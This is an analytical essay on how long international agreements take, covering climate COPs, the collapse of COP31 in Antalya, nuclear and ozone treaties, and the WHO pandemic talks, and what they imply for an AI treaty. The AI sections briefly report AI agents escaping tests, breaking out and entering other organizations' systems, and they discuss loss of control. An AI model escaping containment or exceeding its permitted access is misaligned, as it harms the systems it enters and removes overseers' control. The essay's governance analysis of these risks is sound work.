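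The first COP, in Berlin, started the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol required 37 industrialized countries and the European Community to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets. In 2012 governments adopted a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but countries ratified it so slowly that it entered into force on the last day of the period it covered.

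The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped negotiated targets. Every country, rich or poor, writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. Governments must report on their progress, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet their pledges. Every five years they review whether the pledges add up to the agreement's goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

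| Agreement | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| Kyoto's second round of targets | December 2005 | December 2012 | December 2020 | 15 years |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months |

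The table makes the Paris Agreement look quicker than it was, because it leaves out an earlier, failed attempt at the same treaty. In Bali in 2007, governments set a two-year deadline for agreeing on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a group of leaders drafted a short accord, but a few countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected, and the conference only "took note" of it. Counting from Bali, the Paris Agreement took nearly nine years.

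Ratification caused most of the Kyoto Protocol's delay. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The United States accounted for more than a third of the relevant emissions, so the other countries could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

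Negotiators designed the Paris Agreement to avoid a repeat. On the last day of talks, American officials found that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide emission targets, which might have required a Senate vote. The organizers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction, so President Obama could join on his own authority. Countries ratified the agreement quickly, largely because it demanded so little of them, and it took effect within eleven months.

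Governments left much of their disagreement to be settled in the Paris Agreement's detailed rules. They adopted most of these rules in 2018, but not those for carbon markets, which let one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them toward its own pledge. They argued over how to stop both countries from counting the same cut and over what to do with old Kyoto credits, and talks failed again in 2019. Governments settled the main principles in 2021 and finished the rules only in November 2024, nine years after adopting the agreement.

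### The voting rule that governments never adopted

The 1992 climate convention left it to the first COP to adopt rules of procedure, including the majorities needed for votes. At that meeting in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus, so the conference could not agree on the voting rule. Governments have never formally adopted the draft rules, but they have applied all except the voting rule ever since and decide nearly everything of substance by consensus.

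One of those draft rules carries any unfinished item over to the next session's agenda. This keeps the item under discussion, but it also lets a government postpone a decision by a year without defeating it.

A conference president can declare consensus despite an objection, and a few have done so. In 2010 Mexico's foreign minister declared the Cancún agreements adopted although Bolivia was objecting. In 2012 the Qatari president of the Doha conference overruled Russia in the same way. Russia retaliated in June 2013 by refusing to accept the agenda of a preparatory meeting, so one of the negotiating bodies lost its entire two-week session. Russia then got "decision-making in the UNFCCC process" onto the COP's own agenda, where the item is still open thirteen years later. A president can occasionally override one isolated country, but probably not a large producer with a bloc of allies.

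The consensus rule favors governments that are content with existing policies, because those policies continue if a text fails, and any one of these governments can block a text by objecting. Governments that want change have to accept weaker wording to win each signature.

### Rich countries, poor countries and money

The convention divided countries into developed and developing ones, using lists that have barely changed since 1992. Developed countries were asked to act first and help developing countries pay for their efforts, because they had caused most of the past emissions and had more money. This was fair at the time and made it easy for developing countries to join, but the treaty kept the categories fixed as the world economy changed. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions but is still listed as a developing country, with no duty to pay.

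This division was the Senate's main objection to Kyoto. Paris softened it by asking every country for a pledge, which moved the argument from who must cut emissions to who must pay. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They first exceeded that sum in 2022, according to the UNFCCC's draft conference decision, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). In 2024 they promised $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

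In climate negotiations, a government that expects help paying for a solar program or a sea wall can withhold its agreement on emissions until the help arrives, and donors can withhold the help until the government agrees. Because the conference adopts its main decisions together at the end, a dispute over finance can delay all of them.

### How the Antalya Pact collapsed

The most recent COP, the 31st, shows how a negotiating text can shrink and then fail. Turkey hosted the conference in Antalya in November 2026, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. He wanted a "cover decision", an overarching political statement of what governments will do next. No treaty requires one, but recent conferences have usually ended with one.

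At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, governments for the first time called on countries to contribute to transitioning away from fossil fuels. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, supporters of that goal wanted a roadmap for reaching it. Other countries refused, and the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil, the host, began a voluntary roadmap outside the negotiations.

The European Union and its allies tried again in Antalya. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, reconstructed the last days from unnamed sources. Delegates received no new texts between Thursday, November 19, and early Sunday. On Saturday evening the EU, with some island states and very poor countries, told the organizers that it would reject any outcome without the roadmap. Negotiators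 from other developing countries then told the organizers to leave out anything that lacked consensus, including voluntary initiatives.

Bowen later said Saudi Arabia had told him of the fossil fuel wording that "these words must be out", as quoted in Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026). His final draft recalled the Dubai agreement "in its entirety" without naming fossil fuels, but included a target and a deadline for carbon capture, a technology oil producers favor. A last proposal added a veiled reference to a phaseout, which satisfied nobody. On Sunday afternoon more than 90 countries objected, including the EU's members, Britain and the Marshall Islands, according to Winters and Bittle (2026) in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy’s ‘darkest moment’*. The talks had overrun by nearly fifty hours, more than at any previous COP.

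Chatterjee and Kung blamed the EU, writing that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Campaigners blamed the oil exporters who had kept the wording out. Both accounts can be true, because consensus gives a veto to those who want a stronger text as well as to those who want a weaker one. Countries that want a stronger text usually give in, since a weak decision seems better than none, but in Antalya they did not.

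A vote might not have rescued the roadmap either. The EU claimed that 130 countries supported it, while Chatterjee and Kung counted more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support it. At least one figure must be wrong, because together they exceed the number of countries in the world. Several of the groups were also divided. It is far from clear that the roadmap had a majority, let alone the two-thirds or three-quarters that many treaties require.

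### What the talks have achieved

Despite the collapse, governments made decisions on finance, adaptation and help for workers who lose jobs as economies give up fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Most were modest, such as moving the Adaptation Fund, which governments created in 2001, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments left a $120 billion target for adaptation undecided, although around 80 countries signed a voluntary goal to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. COP30 had likewise produced a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035 and a first set of indicators for measuring adaptation.

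Emissions are the harder test of the negotiations. The world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is roughly two-thirds more than in 1990, the year the negotiations received their mandate, but 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the conflict in Iran has reduced oil use. Total emissions, which include those from deforestation, will still rise, but their growth has slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

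Projections of future warming have improved more than emissions have. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) wrote that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. Simon Stiell heads the UNFCCC's secretariat and has an interest in this comparison, which assumes that every government fulfills its pledges. *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C under current policies, which would still preserve most of the improvement.

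People disagree about how much the COPs have contributed to progress on emissions. Their defenders argue that pledges work without penalties because they make governments collect data, set targets and report on them, which governments might otherwise put off. They add that regular deadlines give journalists and opposition parties something to hold ministers to. By November 9, 2026, 163 countries had submitted their latest pledges, although these had been due in February 2025. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

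Cheaper technology explains a lot too. Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, told leaders in Antalya that one in a hundred cars sold worldwide was electric a decade ago, and that nearly one in three will be this year. About half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid are in China, whose government had strong industrial reasons to build both. The Paris process probably encouraged such policies by signaling that demand would last, but nobody can measure its contribution with much confidence.

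To keep warming as little above 1.5°C as is still possible, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable.

### Proposals to reform the conferences

The most far-reaching proposal is to let governments vote. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment that would allow votes as a last resort. Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026) reports that governments put it on hold again on the first day of COP31. Tuvalu asked the conference to examine ways of voting when talks deadlock. Panama went further and announced that it would object to, and so in effect veto, any outcome that did not open a path to decisions by simple majority, as quoted in Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026).

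The convention already allows three-quarters of those voting to amend it, so governments could pass the amendment without consensus. But three-quarters of the parties would then have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did. An oil exporter that did not ratify could say that the votes did not apply to it. Many smaller countries also value consensus because it gives them a hearing they would lose if large blocs could outvote them.

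Another idea is to give up cover decisions, as one developing country's negotiator asked the organizers in Antalya to do. The conference would then decide only the items on its agenda, and a quarrel over a political statement could no longer overshadow them. But some of the most important commitments, including the one from Dubai, came from broad political bargains that no narrow agenda item would have produced.

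In 2024, former officials and scientists, including former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, called for smaller, more frequent meetings and stricter conditions on which countries may host them. The host runs the negotiations, and a new host takes over each year with its own priorities.

On December 3, eleven days after the collapse, Stiell announced reforms that address this last problem. The secretariat will try to make successive conferences follow a multi-year plan, advise hosts more actively on strategy, and spend more of the year talking to governments about likely obstacles. These changes do not end decision-making by consensus, as The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) points out, and the secretariat has no power to end it. Its plan may prevent some of the confusion of Antalya, where several groups complained that nobody had consulted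 them for days, but it cannot resolve the disagreement between Saudi Arabia and the EU over what the text should say.

### The same rule in talks on autonomous weapons

On the weekend that COP31 collapsed, a UN negotiation about AI ended similarly. Its subject was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2013 the members agreed to take up the subject, and they have discussed it ever since.

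Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. On November 21, governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that most countries had supported work toward a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short.

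The General Assembly, which can decide by vote, has moved faster than the Geneva talks. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But its resolutions are not binding, and the most important military powers could ignore this one. If the Geneva talks had used voting, they would have produced a text years ago, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to sign it.

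The talks on autonomous weapons are a closer precedent for AI alignment than the climate talks in one respect, because the states with the most advanced technology also have the most to lose from limits. They are a worse precedent in another, because a government may want a weapon that works without human approval, but no government wants an AI system that disobeys it.

### Singapore's framework convention

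In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards but presented no draft. Garekar reports that he named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, terrorists or criminals using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He compared the rules he had in mind to traffic lights, which mean the same thing in New York and Beijing. He also wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a real say. At the same General Assembly, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework for AI.

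If it followed the climate model, such a convention might require each member to name a national regulator and report serious AI incidents. It might also set up a regular conference to negotiate protocols on testing or on limits for autonomous agents. Balakrishnan modeled the separate standards institution on the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which manages global communications networks.

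The attraction of a framework convention is that governments can join before they agree on anything painful. The US Senate approved the climate convention within five months of its adoption, but five years later it rejected the approach taken at Kyoto. In an AI convention, a duty to report incidents would be useful from the first day, because the UN's scientific panel on AI now depends on what companies choose to disclose.

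The climate convention took effect in 1994, but the first binding limits did not take effect until 2005 and applied to emissions starting in 2008. Meanwhile, a country that wanted no limits could attend every meeting, report its emissions and truthfully say that it supported the process. An AI convention could likewise let reluctant governments appear cooperative without accepting limits.

The drafters of an AI convention could avoid some of these delays by deciding at the outset what the climate negotiators put off. They could write a voting rule into the convention, so that the first conference would not need consensus to adopt one. They could also let a technical body update details such as test methods without a new round of ratification, and assign special duties to countries based on a measure such as the computing power on their territory, so that the list of those countries changes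 as the industry does. Each of these provisions would speed up work under the convention but make it harder to agree on the convention in the first place, because governments accept a framework partly because it is vague.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Every country emits greenhouse gases, and none could solve the problem alone. If China stopped burning fossil fuels, two-thirds of the world's fossil emissions would continue. Frontier AI comes from a handful of companies in a few countries, and advanced chips from an even narrower supply chain. An agreement on AI could therefore begin with very few governments, without needing the consent of nearly 200.

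Having few producers also makes each of them harder to do without. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force without the United States and still covered a large part of the rich world's emissions. A limit on frontier AI without the United States would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. A single government could therefore block an effective AI agreement by staying out, much as a single objector can block a decision at a COP, but no voting rule could prevent it.

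AI develops faster than the climate changes, which weakens the comparison between climate and AI agreements. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, and each additional fraction of a degree of warming does more damage, so a late climate agreement is still worth having. Governments had time to review their pledges every five years, though they used it badly. AI companies replace their frontier models within months. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a late AI agreement may fail to prevent some of the dangers it addresses.

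Measurement is another weakness. Governments quarrel about who should cut emissions, but they all count them in tonnes, and a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from, so they can add up their pledges and see how far short they fall. AI has no such unit, so reviewers could not add up governments' safety pledges. An AI version of the Paris Agreement would have to start with pledges about developers' conduct, such as testing every model before release.

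The incentives also differ, and they partly favor agreement on AI. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. A developer that keeps control of its models protects itself first, because agents that escape can damage its own systems, as OpenAI's did. Governments might therefore agree on basic precautions more readily than they agreed on emissions. This advantage doesn't extend to slowing down AI development, because whoever slows down loses out and rivals may gain.

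Cheaper solar panels and batteries also helped climate negotiators, because many countries could cut emissions and save money, which made ambitious pledges easier to offer. AI negotiators lack this kind of help, but safety research could provide it by finding methods that make models both easier to control and better at their work. Companies would then adopt those methods without a treaty.

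## How long agreements take, and why some were quick

Climate negotiators took fourteen years to get from a mandate to binding limits, but governments facing other dangers have sometimes reached agreements in months. Most of the quick agreements followed years of preparation, and the negotiators left out the issues that would have taken longest to settle.

The table below counts time from when governments decided to negotiate, except in three cases. For the test ban, it counts from when talks opened in Geneva. For the IAEA and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded mainly to help developing countries use AI, it counts from when a national leader proposed the organization.

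| Agreement | Start | Adoption or signing | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Dec 8, 1953 | Oct 23, 1956 | Jul 29, 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Oct 31, 1958 | Aug 5, 1963 | Oct 10, 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Mar 22, 1985 | Sep 16, 1987 | Jan 1, 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | May 21, 1986 | Sep 26, 1986 | Oct 27, 1986 | 5 months |
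| UN climate convention | Dec 21, 1990 | May 9, 1992 | Mar 21, 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | Apr 7, 1995 | Dec 11, 1997 | Feb 16, 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 11, 2011 | Dec 12, 2015 | Nov 4, 2016 | 4 years 11 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 1, 2021 | May 20, 2025 | Not yet | 5 years so far |
| WAICO agreement | Jul 26, 2025 | Jul 16, 2026 | Not by Nov 10, 2026 | Over 15 months |

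The totals depend heavily on the starting date used. The test ban took as long as the Paris Agreement, counting from the first talks in Geneva, but negotiators wrote its final text in under two weeks. The totals also do not reflect differences in content. The climate convention took less time than the Montreal Protocol but set no binding limits. Montreal's limits began to apply in July 1989, a little over four years after its mandate.

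WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed* (2026). It had a single sponsor, and its members accept no inspections or limits on their AI developers.

### Six months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not disclose the accident for nearly three days, while fallout spread across Europe. On May 21 the IAEA's Board of Governors called for two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on sending help. Experts from 62 states began drafting in Vienna on July 21 and agreed on both texts by August 15, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's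 members adopted them by consensus on September 26, and 50 countries signed at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

The notification convention took effect on October 27, six months after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent simply by signing. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day it was open for signature, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

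The convention's main requirement is narrow. If an accident at a reactor or similar facility may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries at risk. It must then supply details such as the time, place and likely cause.

The experts already had a text to work from, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which resulted from work that began with an expert meeting in June 1982. The Soviet Union had helped write these voluntary guidelines, and they became the basis of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

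Governments agreed only to what everyone could accept. They rejected proposals to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and to require states to report smaller accidents. The resulting text probably would not have changed much that April. The head of the Soviet delegation maintained that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realized that fallout would leave the country, and a government has no duty to notify anyone if it believes the fallout will stay within its borders.

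The convention also took longer to bind the states that mattered than its date of entry into force suggests. The Soviet Union ratified it in December 1986 and the United States in 1988, although most countries with nuclear power plants had promised to observe it voluntarily from the start. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties.

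More demanding nuclear treaties took longer, even when the same agency hosted them. The companion treaty on emergency help, which many countries needed new laws to carry out, took effect four months later. A convention on protecting nuclear material took from 1979 to 1987, and one on liability for accidents from 1963 to 1977, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. Governments did not have a binding treaty on running nuclear power plants safely until October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

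An AI treaty could copy the notification duty with few changes. The duty would work better if it were triggered by something a developer can observe, such as an agent entering another organization's systems, rather than by a judgment about how serious the event might become.

### The test ban: ten days in Moscow

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating an end to nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most.

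The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders more interested in an agreement. President Kennedy announced new talks on June 10, 1963. On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a ban on nuclear tests that left out underground ones. Delegations from the two countries and Britain met in Moscow on July 15 and initialed a treaty on July 25. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on October 10, 87 days after the Moscow talks opened.

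Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. Each country could watch for explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own instruments, so the treaty has no verification body. The negotiators could also work from the text of a partial ban that the United States and Britain had proposed in August 1962. Only three states had to agree. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

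The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. Its members moved their tests underground and carried out well over a thousand more. Governments adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not taken effect because 44 named states must all ratify it and some have not.

A partial agreement on AI could similarly begin with what governments can already check from outside. Satellites can find most data centers above ten megawatts, so states could agree to declare those before settling how to inspect the work inside. Developers might then move some training to smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

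### Montreal: limits on an industry

The Montreal Protocol took longer than the other two, but it made an industry give up profitable products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs, and they called for work on a protocol. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

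Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986 and took nine months. The United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, while the European Community preferred little more than a cap on production. They agreed to cut consumption to half its 1986 level by 1999. The original text covered only five CFCs and three related gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years.

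A few companies made most of these chemicals. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave other governments a reason to join.

The negotiators acted before researchers had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and some of the strongest evidence came out weeks after the treaty was adopted. Governments therefore arranged for regular scientific reviews and an easy way to tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

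### When a shock was not enough

COVID-19 killed millions of people and affected every country, so it was a much bigger shock than Chernobyl. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on future pandemics. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later. Five years after the decision to negotiate, the agreement is still not open for signature.

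The Pandemic Agreement is being held up by an annex on sharing pathogens and the products companies develop from them. A country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating companies would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and medicines for WHO to distribute. Governments must adopt the annex before the agreement opens for signature, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). They missed a May 2026 deadline and are now aiming for May 2027, a target they repeated in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries will then have to ratify the agreement.

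Developing countries remember that rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that they want recipients to sign legally binding contracts when given access to a pathogen. In September 2026 delegates were still negotiating the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

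The drafters had postponed the hardest question, as climate negotiators did in 1992, but countries could not sign until it was settled, so there was no treaty to use in the meantime. An AI treaty that offered poorer countries access to chips or models in exchange for safety commitments would contain a similar bargain. Its drafters could avoid the same delay by letting the safety commitments take effect separately from the access terms.

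### What the quick agreements had in common

| | Accident convention | Test ban | Montreal | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Chernobyl | Cuban missile crisis | Antarctic ozone loss | COVID-19 |
| Essential parties | Countries with reactors | Three nuclear powers | A few large producers | Countries that find pathogens and countries that make vaccines |
| Scope | Reporting accidents | Tests anywhere but underground | Eight chemicals | Prevention, research, supply and finance |
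| Earlier work | Guidelines of 1985 | Draft of 1962 | Convention of 1985 | Existing health regulations |
| Practical help | IAEA as host | Detection without inspectors | Substitutes within reach | WHO as host |

Three successes are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since they were chosen because they were quick. The Pandemic Agreement also had a shock, earlier work and an experienced host, but it still stalled. It differed from the others most clearly in its broad scope and its dispute over who gets what.

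AI meets some of the conditions for a quick agreement. Only a few parties would be essential, chiefly the United States and China, and the scope could be narrow. The incidents of 2026 were a shock, but a much smaller one than Chernobyl. No existing body is an obvious host for an agreement, since the UN's scientific panel has no mandate to prescribe policy and the network of testing institutes does not include China. No developer can yet offer a substitute for the frontier models that is as capable and reliably under control.

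### The same periods in AI progress

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table compares this with growth at METR's earlier estimate of about seven months.

| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Moscow talks to test ban in force) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months (Chernobyl to convention in force) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
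| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 39 months (climate convention, mandate to force) | 1,800 times | 48 times |

These figures illustrate the mismatch between the speed of negotiation and the speed of AI progress, and are not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Growth of 1,800 times would turn a horizon of three working days into more than twenty years of one person's work. Nobody could time people on such tasks, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But even at the slower rate, if an AI agreement took 39 months, as the climate convention did, models would by then be very different from those the negotiators had in mind.

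Only the accident convention went from start to entry into force within a year. In November 2026 Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even if they met that deadline, ratification might not have begun by then, and time horizons would have grown tenfold if METR's trend held.

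### Designs that save time

Once negotiators agree on a text, one way to shorten the wait is provisional application, in which a state starts to follow a treaty before the treaty formally binds it. The Netherlands applied the accident convention provisionally from October 27, 1986, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years. But a state can usually stop provisional application by giving notice, and some constitutions do not let a government take on such duties without the legislature's approval.

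Treaties can also require fewer ratifications. The UN treaty on protecting life in the high seas needed sixty, and governments took two years to reach that number after it opened for signature. AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reported that the treaty would take effect in January 2026. WAICO needs only three ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, warned that WAICO might therefore start with three members, two of whom would form a quorum, and become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

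A low ratification threshold does not speed up an agreement if governments are in no hurry. The 1963 nuclear liability convention needed only five ratifications but took fourteen years to enter into force. China was the first founding member to approve the WAICO agreement, almost four months after the signing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

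The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, has had a similar experience with its AI convention. Its negotiators worked for about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by the organization's member states. The European Union, one of the first to ratify, did so in May 2026, twenty months after signing, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

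For an AI treaty, which countries ratify matters more than how many. If a treaty took effect once three small countries had ratified it, its institutions would start work early, but it would not bind any frontier developer until that developer's government joined.

A treaty can be updated much faster if members can change its technical parts without a new ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment and ratification. ICAO's aviation standards take effect unless a majority of member states object.

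WHO's members used a related method while the pandemic talks dragged on. In June 2024 they amended their existing health regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. This method saves time but still lets countries opt out, as the United States did.

The main text of an AI treaty could contain the duties to test models and report incidents, while an annex that members can change by vote could set compute thresholds, test methods and reporting forms. Legislatures would have to approve the voting procedure without knowing what later votes would decide. The annex would be easier to accept if votes could update existing duties but not create new ones.

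Preparation before a crisis may save the most time. The IAEA's guidelines attracted little attention in January 1985, but they let experts write a treaty in under four weeks when governments suddenly wanted one. The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents, published in February 2025, could serve the same purpose. MIRI's draft treaty is much more complete, but its central provision is a halt to frontier training, so governments that wanted a modest agreement after an accident would have to write most of it from scratch.

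### The case against haste

Negotiators who hurry may choose the wrong rules, and treaties are hard to correct. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but turned out to be a significant cause of global warming. Governments first proposed bringing HFCs under the protocol in 2009. They agreed on an amendment in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. An AI treaty written in 2023 would probably have relied on compute thresholds of around 10^26 operations and would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

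A rushed agreement might also address the wrong danger. Negotiators who met just after the Hugging Face incident might have concentrated on agents that break out of tests and paid too little attention to terrorists using AI or to AI systems that do AI research. Governments could then cite the treaty as a reason not to negotiate another. Some delegations in the pandemic talks similarly say they have no reason to rush, given what is at stake.

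Slow negotiation offers little protection against these mistakes. Decades of climate meetings have not corrected the convention's outdated lists of rich and poor countries. A treaty's text also ages while governments debate and ratify it, so a slower treaty may reflect an older understanding of the danger. Delay also does political harm, as one of the Pandemic Agreement's architects warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

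Drafters can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the treaty an end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. An AI treaty might run for two or three years, although a government that disliked it could wait for it to expire.

The risk of haste also depends on what governments are deciding. If a duty to report incidents is badly designed, it wastes some staff time and members can revise the form, but a badly chosen training limit could exempt dangerous models or stop useful ones. A power to shut down data centers could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Governments can therefore agree on reporting quickly and take longer over limits and shutdown powers. The IAEA's members did much the same in September 1986, when they adopted the duty to report accidents and sent the tougher proposals to the Board of Governors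 to discuss later.

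## The United States, China and the incentive to stay out

A quick agreement on AI could have very few members, but they would have to include the United States and China. The US government rejects global governance of AI, while China supports it in principle. Each also fears falling behind the other if it holds back, which can keep them out of an agreement that would benefit both.

### A small model of the race

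Suppose two countries each choose whether to continue developing the most powerful AI or to restrain themselves. A country that continues while its rival restrains gains an advantage worth W if all goes well. With probability p it causes a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, which costs it L. If both restrain, each gets a smaller but safe benefit, b. Continuing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pL on average, which is more than b when

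p < (W − b) / (W + L)

With W = 10, b = 6 and L = 100, the limit is 4/110, or 3.6%. A government that puts the risk at 2% will be tempted to continue, even though it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

The highest risk a government will tolerate depends on the assumed payoffs. If winning is worth 20, the limit is 11.7%. If restraint is worth 9, perhaps because the two countries share the benefits of safer AI, the limit drops to 0.9%.

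The choice also depends on what happens when the rival continues. Suppose a country loses 10 if it restrains itself and its rival wins. If both countries continue, they break even on average, but they hurry, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows one country's average result at two levels of risk.

| | Risk of 2% (3% if both continue) | Risk of 5% (8% if both continue) |
|---|---|---|
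| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| It continues, rival restrains | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Both continue | −3 | −8 |
| It restrains, rival continues | −11.8 | −14.5 |

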